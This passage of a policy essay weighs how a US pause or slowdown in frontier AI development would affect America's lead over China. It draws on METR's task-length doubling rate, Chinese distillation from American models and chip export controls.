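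At the present pace, a few months make a large difference in capability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) finds that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled human up to 27 hours. At that rate, if the best Chinese model were seven months behind, it would be at about seven hours.

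The next table shows what would happen if American progress stopped completely and Chinese progress continued at METR's rate.

| US lead today | Position today | After a 6-month US halt | After a 12-month US halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US tasks 1.8 times as long | Chinese tasks 1.8 times as long | Chinese tasks 5.7 times as long |
| 7 months | US tasks 3.8 times as long | US tasks 1.2 times as long | Chinese tasks 2.6 times as long |
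| 12 months | US tasks 10 times as long | US tasks 3.2 times as long | Equal |

So a six-month halt might erase most of the United States' lead or put the country behind, depending on a figure that experts can't determine precisely. A year's halt would erase the lead in all three cases.

Most proposals are much milder than a complete halt. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That would use up less than a third of a seven-month lead. But the lead might matter most when AI research is about to be automated, because the first country to automate it could quickly extend its lead.

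China would probably also find it easier to catch up than to overtake. Its developers learn from American models and published research, and some train directly on American models' outputs. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that American officials and people who know the Chinese companies disagree about how much this helps. If it helps a lot, an American halt would also slow Chinese developers once they had no better models to copy. The last column of the table would then be too pessimistic.

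Chip controls could let America slow down while losing less of its lead over China. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence was still the second-tier H200, and he thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. The Commerce Department's November rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese progress as a whole slowed by half, a year's halt in America would shrink a seven-month lead to one month. But releasing models half as often might not halve progress, since each release could be a larger step.

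The controls make an agreement harder to reach because they convince Chinese leaders that Americans who talk about safety really want to hold China back, and they encourage China to build chips that foreign inspectors can't count. A voter who thinks an agreement is impossible should want strict controls and a modest slowdown at home, but one who thinks it is achievable might support offering to relax the controls in return for inspections.

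Congress could also make a slowdown conditional on American developers keeping their lead over China. Many of China's best models are free to download, so a US agency could test them as they came out. The law could suspend the American limits whenever the gap fell below, say, three months. The agency wouldn't see models that Chinese companies did not release. Still, a voter who wants slower AI but fears falling behind could support such a law without having to trust China.
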